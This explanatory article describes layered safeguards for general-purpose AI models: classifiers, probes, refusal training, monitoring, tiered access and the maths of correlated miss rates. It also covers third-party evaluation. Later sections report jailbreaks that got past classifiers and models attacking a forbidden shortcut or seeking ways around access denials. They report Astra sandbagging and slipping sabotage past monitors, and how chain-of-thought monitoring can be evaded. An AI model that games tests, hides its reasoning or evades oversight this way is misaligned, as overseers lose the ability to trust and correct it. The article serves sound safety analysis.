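# Layered safeguards for general-purpose AI models and third-party evaluation

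## What are layered safeguards and third-party evaluation?

Layered safeguards are multiple protective measures that a developer places around an AI model so that one may stop a harmful use or action that another has missed. Engineers call this defence in depth. Third-party evaluation is the assessment of a model, its safeguards or its developer's practices by a body outside the developer. The two subjects are connected because most of the layers are inside the developer's own systems, where outsiders cannot directly observe how well they work.

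The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research that more than 100 experts advised on, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, rather than one specialised function (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This includes a model that writes text, solves mathematics problems and operates a computer, but not a program that only plays chess.

Much of this subject depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is a trained program that takes an input and computes an output. A system is the product that people use, and it contains one or more models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. For safety purposes, the deployed system also includes the filters,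 monitoring and account rules placed between the model and its users, so the same model can be dangerous with one set of filters and fairly safe with another.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters and account rules. Safeguards trained into the model remain, but users can often undo them by training it further.

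### One harmful request and six layers

Suppose a person asks a commercial chatbot for help making a dangerous virus. The first layer of safeguards was applied months earlier, during training. Developers can remove material on dangerous subjects from the training data so that the model learns less about them. They must decide what to remove without knowing who will ask the model for what, and the same virology paper may help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. The datasets are also too large to clean without error.

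A safety classifier (a separate automated system) examines the request before the model answers. This input check can catch a request whose wording reveals a harmful purpose. However, an innocent-looking question sometimes leads to a harmful answer, which the check cannot examine because the model has not written it yet.

If the request passes, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to refuse such requests. The model can draw on the conversation so far, which gives it more context than a single message, but it cannot check whether the person is the vaccine researcher they claim to be. Developers also need examples of an attack before they can train a model to resist it, so this training does not cover new attacks.

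An output check then examines the answer. Any harmful content is now in the text, even if the request looked harmless. But an answer that is harmless by itself can still supply part of something harmful, and checking that answer alone does not reveal the other parts.

In account-level monitoring, the company looks across a user's conversations for signs of misuse and may restrict or close the account. It can check only its own records, so it misses what the same person does under another name or with another company's model. Monitoring also tends to catch misuse only after the model has given some of the answers.

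The last layer operates outside the developer. A person with instructions for making a virus still needs materials, and firms that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify customers' identities. These firms see the order but not the conversation that led to it. Screening does not stop someone who can get the material without ordering it from a firm that screens.

Developers differ in which of these layers they use, and they differ widely in how much they tell the public about them.

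### When nobody asked for harm

The user in the virus example meant harm, but a model can also cause harm that its user never wanted. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which somebody intentionally uses a system to cause harm, from malfunction, in which the system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Malfunctions include mistakes such as false information or faulty code, but the kind that matters most here is a harmful action by an AI agent, a system that can use tools, browse the web or run code with little human oversight. Such actions are no longer a concern only in the laboratory. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR news report from autumn 2026, links the recent growth in outside evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI to a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers did not expect.

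Developers have further layers of protection against this kind of harm. They can monitor a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act, for signs of a harmful plan. This works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model then does, and training a model on the monitor's verdicts can teach it to leave out the suspicious steps. Developers can also confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment that limits its effect on the outside world, but this prevents it from doing tasks that need such an effect. They can also require a person to approve each plan, although people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and many decisions come too fast for anyone to review.

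Sorted by the danger they address, the layers fall out roughly as follows.

| Layer | Misuse by a user | Harmful action by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training, including refusal training | Removes dangerous knowledge and teaches the model to decline | Shapes what the model does when nobody has asked for harm |
| Input check | Blocks requests that look harmful | Little use, since the request was innocent |
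| Output check | Blocks harmful answers | Useful if it covers actions as well as text |
| Account-level monitoring | Finds patterns and closes accounts | Little use, since the customer is honest |
| Monitoring of the chain of thought | May show that the model is working towards a harmful answer | May show a harmful plan before the model acts |
| Sandbox | Limits what an attacker can do through the model's tools | Limits the damage of an unwanted action |
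| Human approval | Little use if the person who approves is the attacker | Lets a person stop the action |
| Measures outside the developer | Screening of DNA orders, checks on customers | Isolation of affected computers, offline backups |

Input checks and account reviews are two of the most effective layers against malicious users, but they do very little when a model goes wrong while working for an honest user. A developer can therefore have strong safeguards against misuse and weak ones against a model that goes wrong on its own, and testing the safeguards against misuse gives no information about the others.

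### Why developers stack them

Developers use several layers of safeguards because no single layer is reliable. Bengio and colleagues call the available technical safeguards "useful but imperfect", and cite an initiative in which members of the public submitted more than 60,000 different successful attacks on leading models. In the November 2025 update to the same *International AI Safety Report* series, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The estimate uses figures that developers reported for their own models released up to July 2025. The rate had been falling, and it may well have fallen further for models released since then.

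Both editions compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The 2026 edition also compares them to protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together reduce infections a good deal.

The comparison depends on the layers being independent, and Bengio and colleagues include this condition in their definition of defence in depth. If the same trick defeats both the input check and the model's refusal, the two layers protect about as well as one. The November 2025 update claims that layering "can offer much stronger protection", but it also reports research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several layers together. It concludes that the overall effectiveness of present measures remains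 uncertain, partly because of a lack of shared ways to measure it. Adding layers is therefore sound in principle, but how much a particular set of them protects has to be tested.

There is also no agreed way of counting layers. The update arranges them by stage: training, safeguards in the deployed product, monitoring after deployment (for example, marks in AI-generated content that let investigators trace it), and the resilience of society, meaning its capacity to resist harms, recover from them and adapt. The input check and the output check belong to a single layer under this scheme but count as two in the virus request example. Readers can learn little from a company's statement that its model has five layers of protection unless they know what the company has counted and whether the layers can fail separately.

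In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues note that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about AI's broad effects on society, such as those on employment.

### Who the outside evaluators are

Third-party evaluators of AI models include government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and non-profit organisations. Among the non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has built its own tasks for measuring how much a model can do autonomously, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Commercial firms have also entered the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluators, who come from outside the developer but work inside it with access much like an employee's. Academics and civil society groups can also act as evaluators, as Anka Reuel,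 a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who works on AI evaluation, told NPR. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for legislation on independent verification, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

An outside evaluator can still have a conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, under which it promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. These ties do not show that an evaluation is wrong. But "third-party" means only that the evaluator is outside the company, so its degree of independence has to be established case by case.

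Evaluators also differ in what they examine. They may assess a model's capabilities, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. They may assess the safeguards, by testing whether someone seeking that help could get it from the deployed system. Or they may assess the company's practices, such as whether it carries out the tests and monitoring it promised. A good result in one of these areas does not imply a good result in the others. A very capable model may be acceptable if its safeguards work, and weak safeguards may do little harm if the model has little dangerous knowledge.

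### What an outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, gives the most detailed account of the purposes of third-party evaluation. It distinguishes confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In a confirmatory assessment, a third-party assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests to see whether they give the same results, review whether a test measures what it is supposed to, or examine the whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion that the model is safe enough. For layered safeguards, the assessor might check whether the design avoids a single point of failure.

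In a robustness assessment, the assessor tests the developer's claims using other methods of its own choosing. These include adversarial testing, in which testers try to get past the safeguards much as an attacker would. Assessors measuring what a model is capable of may want a copy with little safety training, since refusals would hide its abilities, but to test whether the safeguards hold, they need a copy with representative safeguards in place.

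Supplementation means that outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, as when biosecurity specialists design a test for the developer's internal use. This can improve the developer's work considerably, but it is not a check on the developer's claims, and the Forum does not present it as one. A developer's statement that third parties took part in testing therefore does not establish whether any of them tried to disprove its claims.

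The Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal work and does not replace it, and that developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield meaningful results. This is a reasonable description of current practice, but it comes from the parties being assessed and leaves them largely in control of what to open up and when.

### How an outsider can misjudge the whole

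When an evaluator sends harmful requests to a chatbot and gets nothing harmful back, the model may have declined, an input check may have stopped the requests, or an output check may have withheld the answers. These can look alike from the outside. If a single classifier did all the blocking, the evaluator has mistaken one layer for several, and anyone who gets past that classifier will meet no further resistance.

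Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake. If they test the model without its filters, they may collect many harmful answers that an ordinary customer would never receive. Even a harmful answer from the complete product does not show whether account-level monitoring would have caught the user the next day.

Reading the developer's documents helps only partly, because they describe the intended design, which, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, may not match what is running. A test that finds no fault is also weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks are not necessarily low just because none were identified, since testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws.

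Evaluators can test the complete system with every layer switched on and with enough information to tell which layer did what, but the results are still hard to interpret. Reuel told NPR that the wider the scope of an evaluation, from a model to a system to several agents acting together, the more sources of variance affect the final result. An evaluator who tests the complete system measures what the public uses, but has more trouble explaining the result or saying whether it would happen again.

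## How do the layers of a deployed model work?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Each company considered its underlying model so capable of breaking into computer systems that it built new safeguards before selling the model to the public. Between them, the two products use most of the layers that a developer controls. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers around the model, while OpenAI put more of its new work into the model's refusals and into monitoring its tool use. Nearly all the published figures on how well these layers work come from the companies themselves.

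### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the pair's abilities and safety tests, describes them as two configurations of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and Anthropic at first offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software.

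In a later post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists classifiers, safety training, offline monitoring and access controls. Safety training includes refusal training, but an attacker can often persuade the model to comply anyway. The classifiers are there for those cases.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. As the model processes the request, a probe that runs on all traffic screens its activations, the numbers the model computes internally. If the probe flags the conversation, a classifier, which is a separate AI model trained by Anthropic, examines it. The system uses both results to determine whether to block. Anthropic gave extra weight in the training data to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those make widespread abuse possible. Other classifiers cover biology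 and chemistry, the building of frontier AI models, and distillation, which is training a new model on an existing model's answers.

Products handle blocked requests differently. At launch, Anthropic's own apps fell back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 for an answer and showed the user a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they have switched on the fallback.

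At launch, Anthropic did not tell users when its safeguard against frontier AI development lowered the quality of answers. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the backlash was so intense that Anthropic quickly switched to a fallback that it disclosed to users. When a safeguard is hidden, outside testers may mistake a degraded answer for the model's best.

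Rerouting a request reduces the danger only if the replacement model is much weaker at the task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Opus 4.8 as lacking the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, but Anthropic's own results are more mixed. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get from a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine towards full control of the program. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the measured steps and Opus 4.8 completed 40%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, the scores were 83.8% and 78.1%. The fallback therefore considerably reduces help with building an attack but only slightly reduces help with reproducing a known flaw. Anthropic sends security professionals to Opus 4.8 through a verification programme, so ordinary users presumably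 face some restrictions on that model too.

The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench tasks, on average after 27 turns of a task that allowed up to 300. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, so it did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The conclusion is plausible, but those scores would have shown how much Fable 5, the stronger model, gets done in 27 turns. The tasks were also openly offensive, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifiers catch users who disguise what they want.

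### Turning written rules into a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method on which Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cyber classifiers. The method starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that separates permitted from restricted content. For example, the rules on chemical weapons permit content about high-school chemistry but not about purifying restricted chemicals.

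An AI model without refusal training then writes requests under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers vary these examples by translating and rephrasing them and by adding known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. They also have a model invent new attacks. They then add a pool of harmless material and train a language model as a classifier to tell harmful text from harmless text. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and repeats the process. The permitted side of the list matters as much as the restricted side, because without it the classifier tends to block too much.

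The 2025 design used one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The classifier has to predict this before the answer is complete because users see the text as it appears.

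Sharma and colleagues paid people to attack an early version. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports showed answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But this version also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers then built a milder version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. Both results are good, but the long human test was on the unusable early version, not the milder one.

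The researchers also used a sample of prompts from the human attack to measure what each part contributed. About one prompt in seven got past refusal training alone, one in 50 with the request classifier added, and one in 200 with both classifiers. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about one in six, because the attackers had often changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers were no longer dangerous.

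The programme also found an error in the software around the classifiers that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged harmful content. Testers need to attack the whole system because it can fail to carry out a classifier's correct decision.

### Making the classifiers cheap enough

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further attacks had got past the 2025 design. The harm in these attacks was hard to recognise from the request or the answer alone, so the team built an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. It found more attacks but needed 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

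To bring the cost down they used a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can afford to be wrong often, because a false alarm at this stage only triggers another check and the user notices nothing. The average cost per exchange is

cost of the first stage + share passed on × cost of the second stage.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Average compute per request was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times that of the large classifier alone. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of this, so it had become the obvious part to replace.

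Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a method Anthropic later used in Fable 5. A linear probe multiplies the model's activations by a set of learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In live traffic, it passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, which reduces the average compute to roughly 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

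Such a probe is difficult to train because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score answers that are still incomplete, and a harmful answer usually opens harmlessly. The researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a block. They also gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it was penalised little for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. When the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the combination worked better than either alone. The probe's outputs also overlapped less with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' outputs did with each other, which makes the two layers more likely to err in different places, as the Swiss cheese comparison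 requires.

The researchers compared four systems. They define a serious weakness as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025-style design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
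| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The paper reports that its final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, a compute-heavy baseline. The final system also uses nearly 30 times less compute than the 2025-style design.

Most of the reported drop in false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, seems to have come from something other than the final design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their own copy of the older design blocked only 0.073%, and two of the new systems blocked less than the final one.

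The evidence on robustness is even weaker, because the final figure rests on a single discovery. If the final system were no better than the older design and the attempts were independent, there would still be a chance of about one in nine that testers would find at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. In about 1,700 hours, no tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

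### The safety margin and its price

A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks a request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that look milder than they are. It also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, since an attacker who lowers the score only a little will usually unlock something in the margin rather than something dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

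In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It always aims to block prohibited uses such as ransomware. It also blocks high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weak points. A legitimate test differs from a crime mainly in who does it and with whose permission, and a classifier cannot reliably establish either from the conversation. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but the margin still blocks a large fraction of them. The fourth category is benign work such as debugging and installing patches, where any block is a mistake.

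Making the classifiers stricter also makes them flag more harmless requests by mistake. Before relaunching Fable 5 after a suspension in June, Anthropic trained another cyber classifier to block a technique that outside researchers had reported. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

Anthropic put the share of sessions that trigger a fallback at under 5%, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Cunningham and colleagues' probe-based system blocked 0.05% of queries on an earlier Claude model. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Still, a gap of up to a hundredfold is consistent with Fable 5's classifiers having a much wider margin. The average also hides large differences between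 users, since a biologist was blocked constantly while a novelist may never be.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) most clearly shows the drawbacks of a wide margin. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Harmless and harmful work in biology can be very hard to tell apart. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic could have held back the whole model until it had a more precise classifier, which it thought would take weeks or months. It chose instead to release the model at once and have people with biology questions use a weaker one. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad.

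In August Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers far more everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, according to Anthropic.

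On these figures, Anthropic was willing two months later to answer roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests that the launch classifier had diverted. The margin therefore mostly affected users with innocent questions. The effect of the narrowing on safety is less clear. If a developer only moves the limit, reducing false positives means missing more harmful requests, but a better-trained classifier can reduce both errors. Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and reports checking that it still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But Anthropic gave a percentage only for the drop in fallbacks, not for harmful requests missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change reduced protection.

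By August, the fallback model for blocked biology requests had also changed, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Anthropic maintains that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, but each improvement in the fallback model makes a diverted request somewhat more useful to an attacker. Anthropic has to compare the two models again whenever it changes either one.

### Keeping records and checking identities

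Classifiers of this kind judge a conversation while it is going on. Anthropic also analyses patterns in past traffic to find misuse that only becomes visible later, so customers must let the company keep their data for 30 days as a condition of using Fable 5. Forrester, which advises businesses, warned that little now separates safety monitoring from potential government visibility. This layer therefore reduces customers' confidentiality rather than refusing their requests, and a firm that cannot leave its data with a supplier cannot use the model.

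Tiered access gives vetted users capabilities that the general public does not get. It makes access depend on who the user is, which a classifier cannot identify. The main example is Mythos 5, which is available to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. This lets Anthropic keep a strict limit for the public without denying the model to every vaccine laboratory, but safety now depends a good deal on the vetting and on how well approved organisations protect their accounts.

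These external layers don't help if someone steals the weights. In the system card, Anthropic concedes that a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by theft. The company did not think such attackers were prioritizing this.

### How Astra refuses, and whom

OpenAI built Astra's protection against misuse from similar parts: refusals by the model, classifiers around it and later detection of abuse. *Path to Astra* (2026) classes Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already added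 activation-reading classifiers for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concentrated on refusals for Astra.

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, with the production safeguards off, so an attack that succeeds in the test might still fail against the product. Its fixed set of test prompts uses attacks designed to defeat its earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training, which is a sensible way to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks. If the cyber figure comes from the same kind of test, the gap between Astra and its predecessor is probably real but overstated. Even at 91.5%, about one attack in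 twelve gets past the model and has to be stopped by the other layers.

OpenAI also trained Astra with an adjustable refusal limit, so that the model declines a broader range of requests from accounts assessed as higher risk. Monitoring for these accounts uses more context, including other conversations. This helps against an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, as long as OpenAI can connect the accounts used. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how it assesses an account's risk. A wrong assessment would give a legitimate customer a stricter model, perhaps without the customer knowing why.

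Developers relax these limits for trusted users. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic makes a similar distinction by selling one model under two names. In both cases, a published result means little unless the reader knows which configuration produced it. For example, the exploit-building scores in OpenAI's announcement are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the version most customers use.

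### Stopping the model's own harmful actions

Besides safeguards against people who want to do harm, OpenAI added a misalignment monitor to Astra, a system of classifiers that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company applies this monitoring to all tool use by Astra in its products, and that this takes significant computing power. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. When customers run the model through their own software, the task simply stops. Inside OpenAI, a similar monitor alerts staff, who can shut the work down.

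OpenAI warned customers to expect false alarms, including on long tasks and on work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A false alarm may be more disruptive than a refused question, because the monitor can halt an agent hours into a job.

In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic rated monitoring as only a weak protection against misaligned behaviour when other AI developers or governments use the model, because it can see far less of their use than of use inside its own company.

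OpenAI regards the model's own alignment, its disposition to stay within what people have authorised, as the main protection and the monitor as a backup. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was markedly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. One test gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks, with a forbidden shortcut planted in the surrounding test equipment. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In another test, set in ordinary office settings, Sol looked for a way around a warning or a denial of access in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its other safeguards, but at that rate Astra still needs another layer of protection.

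OpenAI also gives its models a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. In simulated workplace tasks, this policy cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so this layer added little when the model already behaved more safely without it.

OpenAI has since extended the system card to cover two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as well as dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra. People have fewer natural points at which to check what an always-on agent is doing, so the monitor matters more.

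### When the model's reasoning is harder to monitor

Monitoring of this kind depends partly on what the model writes in its chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could sandbag (deliberately underperform in a test) without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and takes this to suggest that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

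These tests show that Astra can evade monitoring, but not that it tends to. OpenAI responds that the model's alignment has also improved, so it should have less to hide. But some of the evidence for better alignment comes from the same chain of thought. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI identified by examining the chain of thought. A model that wrote down less evidence of misbehaviour would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

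The shortcut test is stronger evidence because it measures what the model did. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and OpenAI lists this among the limits of its results. The news outlet Transformer quotes the company's admission that, if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that Astra is already doing this on safety tasks. This is his own suspicion, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

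Other measures do not depend on candid reasoning. The monitor examines the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI isolates its training systems more strictly than before, encrypts stored copies of Astra, and requires new versions to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, although sandbagging could weaken those tests. The company also wants ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought. Activations are an obvious candidate because they exist whether or not the model writes anything down. Anthropic used them when it tested Mythos 5 and detected signs that the model was sometimes aware of being tested without mentioning it. Anthropic also found the model's written reasoning harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

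## How much protection does another layer add?

An extra layer is worth having only if it stops harmful requests that the existing layers miss. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might have three layers: an input check that misses 10% of harmful requests, refusal training that misses 20%, and an output check that misses 30%.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Layers fail independently if a miss by one gives no information about whether another will miss the same request. In that case, the chance that a harmful request gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates:

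P(all miss) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

For the chatbot this is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%. Without the output check it would be 2%, so even the weakest of the three layers removes 70% of the remaining risk. Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all failed in exactly the same cases, they would still fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them would add nothing.

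The general formula does not assume independence. It uses conditional miss rates, which count only the requests that earlier layers have already missed:

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed) × …

Suppose the chatbot's refusal training misses 50% of the requests that got past the input check, and the output check misses 60% of those that got past both. Then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%, of harmful requests get through all three layers. That is five times as many as the product rule predicts, although each layer would score the same as before when tested alone.

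Separate test results for the three layers are compatible with any joint miss rate from zero to 10%. The rate would be zero if no request got past all three. The upper limit follows from a bound in *SAGE*, a proposed design for AI safeguards (Eslamimehr, 2026). If harm requires every layer to miss, the joint miss rate cannot exceed that of the best single layer.

A fairly weak correlation is enough to cause a large error. For two layers, the exact relation is

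P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the chatbot, the input check and the refusal training both miss 5% of requests instead of the 2% that independence would give. This corresponds to a correlation of only 0.25.

The conditional rate is also the one to use when choosing a new layer. Suppose the developer can add a classifier that misses only 10% of all harmful requests but 80% of those that reach it, or a cruder check that misses 50% of both groups. The classifier would reduce the overall miss rate from 3% to 2.4%, and the cruder check would reduce it to 1.5%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions, even over techniques that fail less often.

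### What happens in a real pair of layers

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test used 560 proposed actions that the safeguards should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search for patterns in the text of an action. The others were AI judges, which are language models that read the action and give a verdict.

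The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that the product rule predicts. But when two judges each missed 10.5%, they had 5.2% in common, compared with the 1.1% that the product rule predicts. Each judge missed about half of the actions that the other missed.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

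n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

For the fictitious chatbot with overlapping failures, n is about 2.1, so its three layers protect about as well as two independent ones with the same average miss rate. Two of Yang's judges together were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. These figures count an action as missed if the safeguard only referred it to a person. Combining judges from different vendors brought no clear improvement.

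Extra rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges were already catching every action that the new rules caught. When Yang added the rule layer to any three of the four judges, the improved version stopped exactly the same extra actions as the old one.

However, the fixed rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection covering areas they were not designed for, such as cloud computing. On test material from another research team, the rules and the judges overlapped much more, about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang does not claim that the rules and judges are independent, because the data contained too few joint misses to establish it.

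### Why layers miss the same requests

Layers can share a weakness because developers build them with the same resources. Eslamimehr lists training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as common sources of such weaknesses. If a developer trains two classifiers on the same collection of attacks, neither learns from attacks missing from it. Two classifiers built from one base model may inherit the same misinterpretation of a phrase.

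Classifiers trained on the same written policy can share its gaps, even when each one works as intended. If a constitution like Anthropic's omitted a danger, input and output classifiers trained on it would both tend to allow that danger, and so would a third classifier trained on the same document.

Layers can also fail on the same content. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in another script. If neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can read it, the miss rates that a developer measured in English do not apply.

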